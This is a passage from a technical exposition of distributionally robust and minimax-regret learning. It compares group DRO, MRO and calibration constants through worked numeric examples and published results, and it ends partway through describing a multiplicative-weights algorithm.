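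Logistic regression has a milder version of this problem. If some linear classifier labels every training example correctly, its cross-entropy approaches zero as its parameters grow, but no finite parameters reach zero. The minimax and maximin values are both zero because the set of weightings is compact, but there is no saddle point because no parameters attain the minimum. Limiting the size of the parameters restores a saddle point.

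### Robust training as weighted training

The right-hand inequality in the definition of a saddle point means that $f^*$ minimizes the ordinary risk under the single weighting $w^*$. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for any continuous loss that is convex in the parameters, provided that the parameters and the distributions both form convex, compact sets. Every robust predictor then has the lowest risk in its class on some distribution in the uncertainty set. In the two-group example, minimizing ordinary risk on data with three members of B for every member of A would also give 0.4.

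This equivalence has limited practical use because the right weights depend on the solution. To find them, the learner has to solve the adversary's problem, which Sagawa and colleagues consider no easier than DRO. Simple rules for choosing weights can fail badly. When the researchers gave all groups equal weight in the task of comparing two sentences, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. They suspect that training overemphasized the rare group. The experiment shows the risk of guessing the weights, but it does not test the theorem because the networks have non-convex losses.

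There is also a catch in the other direction. A minimizer of the risk under $w^*$ is certain to be robust only if it is the sole minimizer. Strict convexity is enough to ensure this, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study a problem that has it. Their learner has labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and only unlabelled data from the place where it will use the classifier. The adversary mixes the sources' relations between inputs and labels. For a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ and source weights $\gamma_l$, the objective is

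$$\sum_l \gamma_l\,\theta^\top \mu^{(l)} + S(\theta),$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ summarizes how inputs and labels go together in source $l$, and $S$ is the same for all sources. This is strictly convex in $\theta$, so there is only one robust classifier.

The weights, however, need not be unique. They affect the objective only through the combined vector $\sum_l \gamma_l \mu^{(l)}$. If one source's vector is the average of two others', the adversary can shift weight from that source to the other two in equal parts without changing the objective. The weights are therefore an unreliable guide to which hospital is hardest. Non-unique weights also complicate confidence intervals. Guo and colleagues found that the estimated classifier may not follow the normal distribution that standard intervals assume when the sources are very similar, which makes the weights unstable, or when one source takes nearly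 all the weight.

### When the loss is not convex

The simplest game with a gap between the minimax and maximin risks has two predictors and two groups, A and B. One predictor has a loss of 0 on A and 1 on B, and the other has a loss of 1 on A and 0 on B, so each has a worst-case risk of 1. An adversary who commits first does best by weighting the groups equally. Both predictors then have a risk of 1/2, so the gap is 1/2.

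Equal weights are the least favourable ones here, and both predictors are best responses to them. Both have a worst-case risk of 1, so a learner who trained on exactly the right weights would still end up with that risk. If the learner instead tosses a fair coin to decide which predictor to use, the expected loss is 1/2 on both groups and the gap disappears. Equal weights still do not single out the fair coin, which is the only one with a worst-case risk of 1/2, because a coin of any bias has a risk of 1/2 under them.

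These failures can be seen in a plot where each predictor is a point, with its risk on A along one axis and its risk on B along the other. Minimizing a weighted risk means sliding a straight line, with a fixed slope set by the weights, from the origin towards the points until it touches one. When the losses and the parameter set are convex, the boundary nearest the origin has no dents, and a line of some slope touches each point on it. With non-convex losses, the boundary can have a dent. If the robust predictor lies inside the dent, every such line touches another point first, so no choice of weights makes the robust predictor the minimizer.

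Sagawa and colleagues construct this situation with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust choice has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Every weighting of the two points leads to one of two other solutions, both with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Słowik and Bottou give a similar example with explicit formulas. The two artificial risks are

$$C_1(\theta) = \tanh(1+\theta) + \epsilon\theta^2, \qquad C_2(\theta) = \tanh(1-\theta) + \epsilon\theta^2,$$

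where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Moving $\theta$ away from zero in either direction raises one of the risks, so the robust choice is $\theta = 0$, where both are about 0.76. The slopes cancel there if the two risks have equal weight. But both curves bend downwards at that point, so their average does too, and $\theta = 0$ is a local maximum of the average risk. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average is lowest near $\theta = \pm 2.76$. It is only about 0.10 there, but the worst-case risk is 1.07. Moving more weight to one of the risks raises the worst case of the resulting minimizer to as much as 1.09.

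Part of the equivalence holds without convexity. Słowik and Bottou prove that, for finitely many groups with differentiable risks, every local minimum of the DRO objective is a *stationary point* of some mixture's risk, meaning that the gradient of that risk is zero. The weighted averages of the groups' gradients at the local minimum form a closed convex set. If this set did not contain the origin, it would have a nonzero point $u$ closest to the origin, and a small step in the direction $-u$ would lower every group's risk. The largest risk would then fall too, which is impossible at a local minimum. So one of the averages must be zero, and its weights define the mixture.

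The paper extends this result to infinite sets of distributions under some smoothness conditions, as long as probability cannot escape to infinity. Images meet the requirement on probability because their pixel values are bounded, so the result can cover sets of altered images. For an infinite set, the required distribution may be a limit of mixtures rather than a mixture.

A zero gradient is a much weaker condition than a minimum, as the $\tanh$ example shows. The difference matters in practice because many DRO algorithms alternate between adjusting the weights and reducing the weighted risk. Such an algorithm moves away from $\theta = 0$ in the example, because the robust solution is a local maximum of the weighted risk. Słowik and Bottou doubt that large networks often run into this problem. They cite measurements of curvature during training, in which the loss was nearly flat in most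 directions, clearly curved upwards in a few and only weakly curved downwards in others. They call it a safe bet that extra parameters often fix the problem, but concede that researchers do not understand these loss landscapes well. Their claim is plausible but still a conjecture.

### When the set of distributions is not convex

The gap can also come from the adversary's side. Ding, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, study how to recover an unknown quantity $x$ from a noisy measurement $y$. In their simplest example, $y = x + e$, and the learner believes that $x$ and the noise $e$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The adversary may move each distribution up to a Wasserstein distance of 2, but must keep $x$ and $e$ independent.

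Suppose first that the adversary commits before the learner. The learner then knows both means and can correct for them, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting them and instead uses the whole distance to widen the distributions. This raises both standard deviations from 1 to 3. The best estimate of $x$ is $y/2$, with a mean squared error of 4.5.

Now suppose the learner has committed to $y/2$. The error is $(e-x)/2$, and the adversary can increase it by shifting $x$ and $e$ in opposite directions. With means of $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ and standard deviations of 2, both distributions are still within the permitted distance. The variance contributes 2 to the squared error and the shift contributes 3, for a total of 5. The least favourable distributions therefore do not maximise the error of $y/2$, the learner's best response to them, so there is no saddle point. By symmetry, $y/2$ has the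 lowest worst-case error of any linear estimator, so the gap among linear estimators is 0.5. Ding and colleagues prove that a saddle point exists with arbitrary estimators only if one exists with linear estimators and normal distributions, so this example has no saddle point even when non-linear estimators are allowed.

Sion's theorem does not apply because the set of distributions is not convex. The adversary would benefit from tossing a coin to choose between shifting $x$ up and $e$ down and doing the reverse, because the learner could not correct for a shift whose direction depends on the coin. But a high $x$ would tend to occur with a low $e$, so the two would not be independent and the mixture would lie outside the set. The sets from the previous section that combine group proportions with a ball around each group avoid this problem when the balls are convex, because their mixtures then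 stay inside the set.

Ding and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a saddle point when both of the learner's assumed covariance matrices are positive definite. They first solve the adversary's problem with the means held fixed, which is a convex problem. They then build a matrix that compares the error added by shifting the means with the value of the distance the shift uses up. A saddle point exists exactly when this matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

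The condition is easy to understand in the example. Let each standard deviation be $1+s$ and let the means move by $m$ in opposite directions, so that a distance of $\rho$ allows $s^2 + m^2 = \rho^2$. The squared error of $y/2$ is then

$$\tfrac12(1+s)^2 + m^2 = \tfrac12 + s - \tfrac12 s^2 + \rho^2,$$

which increases with $s$ until $s = 1$. If $\rho$ is at most 1, the adversary does best by widening the distributions as far as possible, exactly as it would when committing first, and the saddle point exists. If $\rho$ is larger, it uses part of the distance to shift the means, and the saddle point disappears. This agrees with their general result that a saddle point always exists for small enough distances. A learner who asks for more robustness in such a problem may therefore lose the equivalence with ordinary training.

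### Randomizing and averaging

The adversary can already mix groups, and a *randomized predictor* lets the learner mix predictors. It is a probability distribution over predictors, from which the learner draws one for each use. Its expected risk on each group is the average of the individual predictors' risks, weighted by their probabilities, so the payoff is linear in those probabilities for any loss. In the picture with one axis per group, randomizing adds every weighted average of the points, which makes the set convex. With finitely many predictors and groups, von Neumann's theorem then guarantees a zero gap between the minimax and maximin values.

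This also works when each predictor is a network. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, assume that the learner has some method for minimizing any weighted average of $m$ losses, each between 0 and 1. By running it $T$ times with changing weights and drawing one of the $T$ solutions uniformly at random, the learner obtains

$$\text{worst-case expected loss} \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}},$$

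where $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution. If the method finds only a solution whose weighted loss is within a factor $\alpha$ of the optimum, $\alpha\tau$ replaces $\tau$. With four groups, an error term of 0.05 requires about 1,100 solutions according to this bound, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Replacing the random draw with a single solution is much harder. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a robust single solution is NP-hard in general, even when the learner can solve every weighted problem exactly, so no efficient method works for all such problems unless P = NP. Good methods for weighted training therefore make robust training easy only when the learner may randomize or the loss has some helpful structure.

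A randomized classifier's guarantee is about expected loss, and its meaning depends on how often the classifier draws a predictor. In the two-predictor example, a fresh coin toss for each person gives everybody an error probability of 1/2, whereas a single predictor would be wrong about everyone in one group. Two people with identical data may then receive different answers, which would be hard to defend in a medical or legal decision. If a company instead tosses the coin once and uses the chosen predictor everywhere, one group has an error rate of 100%, and the guarantee applies only before the toss. The guarantee also requires the adversary to choose the data without knowing the result of the toss. This requirement matters little if the adversary represents ignorance about the mix of groups, but much more if it is a real attacker.

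When the loss is convex in the prediction, the learner can average the predictions instead of choosing one at random. For the earlier learner who may predict only 0.1 or 0.5, the better single choice has a worst-case risk of 0.16. Drawing 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.1 with probability 1/4 gives both groups an expected risk of 0.12 and closes the gap between the minimax and maximin values. The average of these predictions is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and always predicting 0.4 gives both groups a risk of only 0.09. The difference of 0.03 is the variance of the random prediction, which adds to each group's expected squared error.

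Chen and colleagues also use Jensen's inequality to turn their $T$ solutions into one predictor that averages the outputs. This requires the loss to be convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but not in the network's parameters. Jensen's inequality would justify averaging the parameters only if the loss were convex in them. The averaged predictor may lie outside the original class. For neural networks it amounts to one larger network with an extra layer, so robustness requires more computation at each prediction.

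Averaging does not solve the problem for the 0-1 loss. If two classifiers give opposite labels, the average of those labels is not a label. A learner can average predicted probabilities and then apply a threshold, but the guarantee for cross-entropy applies only to the probabilities, not to the resulting labels. The cross-entropy game can therefore have a saddle point even when the game based on the classifier's error rate has none.

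## Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case risk

In the game so far, the adversary gains the learner's whole risk, including noise that no predictor can remove, so a noisy group can dominate training as the one with bad cameras did. Minimax regret optimization (MRO), which Agarwal and Zhang proposed as an alternative to DRO, subtracts the unavoidable part first:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\Big[R_Q(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_Q(f')\Big].$$

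The subtracted term is the *benchmark* for $Q$, the lowest risk that any predictor in the class achieves on $Q$. Savage proposed the minimax regret criterion, but *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (2024) notes that supervised learning had mostly used regret to evaluate predictors and rarely to train them.

### How noise moves the two solutions

In the two-group example, the benchmarks are 0 for group A and 0.08 for group B, so the regrets are $(t-0.1)^2$ and $(t-0.5)^2$. The larger regret is minimized at $t = 0.3$, where both are 0.04. Neither regret depends on B's variance, so the solution is the same however noisy B is.

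The minimax-risk prediction does depend on the noise. If B has variance $v$, that prediction is

$$t = 0.3 + 1.25\,v,$$

for $v$ up to 0.16. Without noise the two criteria agree. Each increase in $v$ then moves the minimax-risk prediction closer to B's mean, although the mean itself has not changed.

| Criterion | $t$ | Risk of A | Risk of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
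| ERM (10% from B) | 0.14 | 0.0016 | 0.2096 | 0.0016 | 0.1296 |
| Minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Minimax risk | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers B's risk by 0.03 and raises A's by 0.05.

Agarwal and Zhang make the same point in their preprint with a fair coin flip as group B and only two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. The prediction 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on A and 0.29 on B, and 0.6 has a risk of 0.25 on A and 0.26 on B. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-case risk of 0.26 is slightly below the 0.29 for 0.3. But the risk of 0.6 is 0.21 higher than that of 0.3 on A and only 0.03 lower on B, so its worst-case regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

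In the published version, Agarwal and Zhang use a family of biased coins instead. The probability of heads, $\mu$, lies between 1/2 and 1, and the learner may predict any number between 0 and 1. DRO predicts 1/2, whose risk is 1/4 for every coin, even one that always lands heads. MRO predicts 3/4, the middle of the range, which reduces the worst-case regret from 1/4 to 1/16. But its worst-case risk is higher, at 5/16 for the fair coin, and its regret is higher than DRO's for every coin with $\mu$ below 5/8.

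For squared error, let $m(x)$ be the average outcome for people with inputs $x$. The risk of $f$ is the average of $(f(x)-m(x))^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes around $m(x)$. Subtracting the benchmark cancels the variance, so if the class contains $m$, the regret is exactly the average squared distance between $f$ and $m$. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* that a learner should minimize the worst case of this distance, because the usual reason for minimizing squared error is to get close to $m$.

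The cancellation also helps with groups that are absent from the training data. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) considers new environments in which $m$ is a weighted average of the training environments' functions and the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The largest regret over the training environments is then also the largest over all these new ones. This can fail for squared error if the noise differs between environments. Suppose a new group in the two-group example has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.2. The prediction 0.4 has a risk of 0.21 on this group, above its worst case of 0.09 over the original two groups, but its regret is only 0.01.

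### When raw risk gives the better choice

Subtracting a benchmark can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors and two distributions. With their small constant set to 0.01, the numbers are:

| Predictor | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Regret on $P_1$ | Regret on $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
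| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

MRO chooses $f_2$, whose worst-case regret is 0.5, over $f_3$, whose worst-case regret is 0.51. DRO chooses $f_3$. Agarwal and Zhang call DRO's choice arguably the right one. This seems right, because $f_2$ is 0.01 better than $f_3$ on $P_1$ but 0.5 worse on $P_2$.

The trouble comes from $f_1$, which is perfect on $P_1$ and useless on $P_2$. Neither method chooses it, but it sets the benchmark on $P_1$ to zero. Without $f_1$, the benchmark on $P_1$ would be 0.5, the worst-case regret of $f_3$ would fall to 0.01, and MRO would choose $f_3$ too. Adding a predictor that neither method chooses can therefore change which of the others MRO chooses. Herman Chernoff raised this objection to Savage's rule in 1954. It does not apply to DRO, because a predictor's worst-case risk does not depend on the other predictors. The objection has some practical relevance in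 machine learning, because a larger network may contain a predictor that works well for one group and is useless for the rest.

### The missing saddle point

The regret of $f$ under a weighting $w$ is $R_w(f) - \min_{f'} R_w(f')$. The first term is linear in $w$. The second is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave, and subtracting a concave function from a linear one gives a convex function. The adversary therefore maximizes a convex function, whereas Sion's theorem requires a concave one.

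The consequence is easy to see without the theorem. If the adversary commits first, the learner chooses the best predictor for the announced distribution and has zero regret. The max-min value is therefore zero in every problem, and there is a duality gap whenever no single predictor is best everywhere. In the two-group example, the regret on a mixture with a share $q$ of group B is

$$(t - 0.1 - 0.4\,q)^2.$$

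For any fixed $q$ the learner can make this zero. A learner who has to commit first can do no better than 0.04.

The way around this is to let the adversary randomize over a finite list of distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$, each with its own fixed benchmark $R_i^*$. If the adversary draws $Q_i$ with probability $\rho_i$, the payoff is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \rho_i\,\big[R_i(f) - R_i^*\big],$$

which is linear in $\rho$. This payoff is different from regret on the pooled mixture. At $t = 0.3$, the regret against an equal mixture of A and B is 0, since 0.3 is the pooled mean and no single prediction does better on the pool. The average of the two group regrets is still 0.04. In the pooled case the learner competes with the best compromise, while in the randomized case the learner competes with a specialist for whichever group the adversary has drawn.

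With fixed benchmarks, the game is group DRO with a constant subtracted from each group's risk. The constants do not affect the learner's best response, which still minimizes the weighted risk. If B has probability $\rho$, the best response is $0.1 + 0.4\rho$ and the payoff is $0.16\,\rho(1-\rho)$. The payoff is highest at $\rho = 1/2$, so the prediction 0.3 and equal probabilities form a saddle point with a value of 0.04.

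Switching to fixed benchmarks does not weaken the protection against mixtures. The best predictor for a mixture cannot have a lower risk than the average of the specialists' risks, so the regret on a mixture is at most the average of the group regrets. If a predictor's regret is at most 0.04 on each group, it is also at most 0.04 on every mixture. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar argument for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

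If the set of weightings is infinite, the learner cannot compute a separate benchmark for each one. Agarwal and Zhang note that the cap $w \le B$ still gives a usable formula, because the worst-case regret of $f$ is the largest weighted difference between its losses and those of any other predictor $f'$. In the earlier four-point example, one predictor has losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the other always has a loss of 2.6. With a cap of 2, the first predictor's worst-case regret is 0.9, which occurs when the last two examples have all the weight. The second predictor's is 2.1, which occurs when the first two examples have all the weight. MRO therefore chooses the first predictor, while DRO chooses the second.

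### An equation that needs convexity

Fixed benchmarks make the payoff linear for the adversary, but the learner's side still needs convexity or randomization. In their preprint, Agarwal and Zhang equate the lowest worst-case regret of any single predictor with the lowest expected regret when the learner may draw a predictor at random, but they do not state such a condition.

The equation fails in the earlier game with two predictors that are each perfect on one group and always wrong on the other. Both benchmarks are zero, so regret equals risk, and the worst-case regret is again 1 for either predictor alone and 1/2 for a fair coin toss between them. The equation holds if the predictor class is convex and the loss is convex in the prediction, because the learner can then average predictors instead of drawing one at random. Otherwise, the result applies only to a learner who randomizes.

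The published version omits the equation, but Agarwal and Zhang still claim that the MRO solution is the solution of weighted ERM for some weighting. They assume that the predictor class and the set of weightings are compact, that the weights are bounded, and that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a limited rate with the prediction. They do not assume convexity, and the assumptions they do make are not enough. A counterexample adds a third predictor with a risk of 0.6 on both groups, which leaves the class finite and therefore compact. MRO chooses this predictor, since its worst-case regret is 0.6 and the specialists' is 1. But under any weights on the two groups, at least one specialist has a weighted risk of 0.5 or less, so weighted ERM never selects the third predictor.

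The proof has a gap because it exchanges an average and a maximum. The algorithm trains a predictor in each round and then adjusts the weights. Its theory bounds each group's average regret over the rounds. The proof applies this bound to the average of the highest group regret in each round, which can be much larger than any group's average regret. If the two specialists alternate, the highest group regret is 1 in every round, while each group's average regret is 1/2.

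The published version does correct a related bound. The preprint's upper bound on worst-case regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, but this can't hold in the two-group example, where every prediction has a worst-case regret of at least 0.04. The published bound adds the lowest attainable worst-case regret.

### Guarantees from a finite sample

A learner with $n$ training examples has to replace both the risks and the benchmarks with estimates. Agarwal and Zhang bound the resulting error when losses lie between 0 and 1 and are Lipschitz, no weight exceeds $B$, and the set of weightings is finite. With high probability, the trained predictor $\hat f$ satisfies

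$$\max_w \text{Regret}_w(\hat f)\;\le\;\text{Regret}_\star + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\text{Regret}_\star$ is the lowest worst-case regret of any predictor in the class. The $O$ notation hides constants and terms that grow slowly with the complexity of the class and the number of weightings. The guarantee is useful only if some predictor does nearly as well as the specialists everywhere.

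The full theorem is sharper than this summary. Its main error term is the square root of the average squared weight divided by $n$. For a group that makes up $1/B$ of the data, the weights are $B$ inside the group and 0 outside, so their average square is $B$ and the main term is $\sqrt{B/n}$, or one over the square root of the number of examples in the group. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this is about 0.13, whereas $B/\sqrt n$ is about 1.24, which is uninformative as a bound for a loss that cannot exceed 1. These figures omit the hidden factors, so they only indicate the scale.

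For squared loss and a convex predictor class, the bound improves to

$$\text{Regret}_\star + O\!\left(\sqrt{\text{Regret}_\star\,\frac{B}{n}} + \frac{B}{n}\right).$$

The improvement comes from comparing two predictors on the same examples. If their predictions are close, the noise in an outcome affects both losses almost equally and mostly cancels in the difference, whereas it remains in the raw loss. When $\text{Regret}_\star$ is zero, only the term of order $B/n$ remains, which is about 0.02 for the waterbirds. Agarwal and Zhang also give the simpler form $O(\text{Regret}_\star + B/n)$ for the general case, but its constant also multiplies $\text{Regret}_\star$, so it does not imply that $\hat f$ approaches the optimum at the rate $B/n$.

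The paper contrasts this with a lower bound for DRO. In its example, two groups are equally likely. All outcomes within a group are the same, and the two groups' outcomes are one unit apart. Predicting the midpoint minimizes the worst-case risk. In a finite sample, one group is usually larger than the other, which moves the DRO prediction towards that group's outcome. With probability at least 2/45, the worst-case risk of the DRO prediction is at least $1/(8\sqrt n)$ above the minimum. The preprint had claimed a slightly larger gap with probability $1 - 1/n$, but reviewers found an error in the proof.

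MRO and DRO perform the same in this example, however. Neither group has any noise, so both benchmarks are zero, regret equals risk, and MRO chooses the same prediction as DRO, with the same error. This agrees with the upper bound, where the square-root term dominates because $\text{Regret}_\star$ is 1/4. MRO's proven fast rate therefore applies when one predictor is nearly optimal on all distributions, and is not a general advantage over DRO.

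In the bounds above, the distribution that is hardest to estimate determines the error bound for all of them. A rescaled version, SMRO, divides each regret by a number that reflects the size of the weights, such as $B_w$, the largest weight in $w$. If one predictor is best on every distribution, the error on each is then of order $B_w/n$, so uncertainty about small groups no longer raises the error bound for large ones.

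When no predictor is best for every group, the rescaling can leave the minority with more regret than the majority. With 10% of the training data from group B, the largest weights are $1/0.9$ for A and 10 for B. SMRO then minimizes the larger of $0.9\,(t-0.1)^2$ and $0.1\,(t-0.5)^2$, which gives $t = 0.2$. The regrets are 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B, a ninefold difference. The prediction has moved halfway back from 0.3 towards 0.1, the best prediction for the majority.

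### Calibration constants

DRO and MRO are both special cases of a more general problem. Słowik and Bottou subtract a *calibration constant* $r_P$ from the risk on each distribution:

$$\min_f \max_{P\in\mathcal Q}\big[R_P(f) - r_P\big].$$

Setting every constant to zero, or to any other common value, gives DRO, because it shifts all the terms equally. Setting each constant to the group's best attainable risk gives MRO. A larger constant for one group allows higher risk on that group.

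In the two-group example only the difference $d = r_B - r_A$ matters, and the solution is

$$t = 0.4 - 1.25\,d \qquad \text{for } -0.08 \le d \le 0.24.$$

DRO has $d = 0$ and MRO has $d = 0.08$. Even the ERM prediction of 0.14 belongs to the family, with $d = 0.208$, the difference between the two groups' risks under ERM. Słowik and Bottou prove more generally that any local minimum of the risk on a mixture is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem if each $r_P$ equals the predictor's own risk on $P$. The mathematics therefore cannot determine which predictor is fair or robust, because a suitable choice of constants justifies any predictor that some weighting would have produced.

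The constants make the choice clearer, because people can more easily discuss whether a 12% error rate is acceptable for a group than whether that group should make up three quarters of the training weight. Słowik and Bottou recommend starting with the best attainable risks because they show what a specialist could achieve.

A different set of constants comes from statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, look for the linear predictor with the highest explained variance in the worst group, where explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. The constant for each group is therefore the risk of the zero prediction, which equals the variance of the outcomes if they average zero. Noise cancels here too, since it contributes equally to both risks. Unlike regret, which compares the predictor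 with a specialist, explained variance compares it with a predictor that uses no information.

In the two-group example, predicting zero has a risk of 0.01 on A and 0.33 on B. Predicting $t$ instead reduces the risk by $0.2t - t^2$ on A and $t - t^2$ on B. For positive $t$, the reduction is smaller on A, where it is largest at $t = 0.1$. The maximin answer is therefore 0.1, compared with 0.3 for minimax regret and 0.4 for minimax risk. Raising $t$ above 0.1 would help B a great deal but reduce the benefit to A.

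Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the maximin solution is the weighted average of the groups' own coefficient vectors that produces the smallest predictions. In the example, this is 0.1, the point closest to zero in the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. If A's mean were −0.1, the interval would contain zero and the maximin answer would be zero, while minimax regret would give 0.2. In general, effects that can be positive in one group and negative in another disappear. This suits a researcher who wants to know which effects all hospitals share, but the predictor may be far from the best one for any of them.

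The characterization also gives a simple computation called magging. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes fitting a regression in each group separately, possibly in parallel, and then finding the combination with the smallest fitted values. Magging depends on squared error. Guo and colleagues point out that cross-entropy has no comparable closed form, so their classification problem needs different methods.

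### Estimating the benchmarks

MRO requires the lowest risk attainable on each distribution, which nobody observes. A specialist's training loss usually underestimates this risk because the specialist has adapted to its own examples. If a large network fits every group's training data perfectly, all the estimated benchmarks are zero, and MRO on the training data becomes ordinary DRO.

An error in one benchmark shifts the solution. If a specialist overfits B and gives a benchmark of 0.05 instead of 0.08, the learner chooses $t = 0.3375$, and the regrets become 0.056 for A and 0.026 for B. If the specialist instead does badly on new examples because it had too little data, the benchmark is too high and the learner gives B too little weight. An equal error in every benchmark has no effect, because the solution depends only on the differences between benchmarks.

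Słowik and Bottou suggest measuring each specialist on held-out data. For a small group, they suggest also training the specialist on the other groups' examples, with a reduced weight chosen by accuracy on the small group's validation data. This works for a handful of groups but not for altered images, because there are far too many possible alterations to train a specialist for each.

Even with a manageable number of groups, the repeated training can be expensive. The algorithm that Agarwal and Zhang propose solves a complete weighted ERM problem in every round. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace these complete solutions with small gradient steps. They rename the problem minimax excess risk optimization, to avoid confusion with online regret. Their simpler method for $m$ groups has three stages:

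1. For each group, train a specialist with $T$ stochastic gradient steps.
2. Estimate each specialist's risk on $T$ fresh examples from its group.
3. Treat these estimates as fixed benchmarks and solve the resulting group DRO problem with another $T$ steps.

The optimization error falls in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, which is close to the best possible rate, and the procedure uses $3mT$ examples. However, the learner has to fix $T$ in advance and has no robust predictor until the third stage.

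A second method trains the specialists and the robust predictor at the same time. In each round it draws one example from every group and compares the robust predictor's loss on that example with the loss of the group's current specialist. Because the specialists are not yet optimal, the method underestimates the regrets at first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough that the rate stays the same up to logarithmic factors. They also adapt the method to groups of different sizes and show that for smooth risks, under suitable conditions, the regret of a group with $n_i$ examples can fall in proportion to $(\log m)/\sqrt{n_i}$. All these results assume convex risks, so they do not cover neural networks.

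Hastings and colleagues avoid the benchmarks altogether for squared error. For each group they let an adversary choose a function $g$ of the inputs, and they minimize the worst value of

$$\max_g\;\mathbb E\big[\,2\,(Y - f(X))\,g(X) - g(X)^2\,\big].$$

The outcome $Y$ enters the expression only linearly, so its noise averages out. In the two-group example $g$ is a single number, and for group B the expression is $2(0.5-t)g - g^2$. Its maximum, at $g = 0.5 - t$, is $(0.5-t)^2$, which equals the regret. In general, the adversary's functions must include the differences between the learner's possible predictors. The version for neural networks simplifies the procedure so that it needs fewer computationally intensive adversarial training steps. On photographs of celebrities, its reported running times are shorter than those of existing methods and its performance is comparable. Overfitting remains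 a danger, because an adversary that can match every residual $Y - f(X)$ in the training data turns the expression back into the raw squared error.

The most direct recent test with neural networks comes from medicine. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as the patients who had the same combination of medical tests. The best attainable loss differs between groups because some tests are more informative than others. The paper estimates this loss, which is each group's benchmark, with nested cross-validation, in which an inner set of splits selects the model and an outer set measures its loss on patients not used in the selection. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, because a benchmark that is too high would lead the learner to neglect the group.

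On 128,680 records of breast examinations, grouped by the available imaging views, their method had a worst-group regret of 0.240, compared with 1.740 to 2.982 for three competing methods designed for patients with different tests. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than the best competitor's (62.2% against 64.5%). The methods also differ in their network designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using regret.

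The results on a survey of 17,005 US adults are less favourable to the new method. The three groups had similar benchmarks, so minimizing regret differs little from minimizing risk. Group DRO on the inputs that all participants shared had a lower worst-group loss than the new method, 0.523 against 0.548, and also a lower worst-group regret, 0.262 against 0.280. When each group had separate inputs, chosen to make the benchmarks differ more, the new method had the lowest worst-group regret, 0.278 against 0.299 for the next best. Group DRO on shared inputs was not available in that comparison.

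Benchmarks were less reliable for small groups. In a study of heart disease at four hospitals, the Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for uncertainty lowered its benchmark from 0.237 to 0.027, which made its regret look 0.21 larger. With separate inputs for each hospital, the method's worst-group regret was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the competing methods. Konti and colleagues say the likely reasons include the unreliable benchmarks and a part of their network that makes the groups' representations more similar. The same benchmarks are used to calculate the reported regrets, so their errors affect the evaluation as well as the training.

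### High risk that regret does not count

Even with perfect benchmarks, equal regret can leave one group with much more error than another. At $t = 0.3$, group B's risk is three times A's. If B's variance were 1, MRO would still choose the same prediction and both groups would still have a regret of 0.04, but B's risk would be 1.04 while A's stayed at 0.04.

Słowik and Bottou recommend examining the benchmarks before any robust training, because no predictor in the class can do better on a group than that group's benchmark. If the benchmark is unacceptable, neither DRO nor MRO can help. The developers then have to find out why even a model trained only on that group fails, and collect better data or change the model.

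A clinic's benchmark, the best attainable loss on its patients, may be high because the clinic orders few tests rather than because the outcomes are unpredictable. Konti and colleagues prove that giving the same patients more tests cannot raise this loss, provided that the model can ignore the new results. More tests might therefore lower the benchmark. Without them, a model can have low regret on the clinic's patients and still predict their outcomes poorly.

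## Computing the saddle point and how much data it takes

The same algorithms can minimize worst-case risk and, once the benchmarks are fixed, worst-case regret. The right weights and the right predictor depend on each other, so the usual method is to play the game many times, adjusting the weights a little after each round.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, derived a method of this kind from Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithms for online prediction. For group DRO with $m$ groups and a step size $\eta$, it works as follows:

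1. The adversary starts with equal weights on the groups.
2. In round $s$, the learner trains a predictor $f_s$ that minimizes the risk under the current weights $w_s$. This is weighted ERM.
3. The adversary multiplies the weight of each group $i$ by $e^{\eta R_i(f_s)}$ and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.
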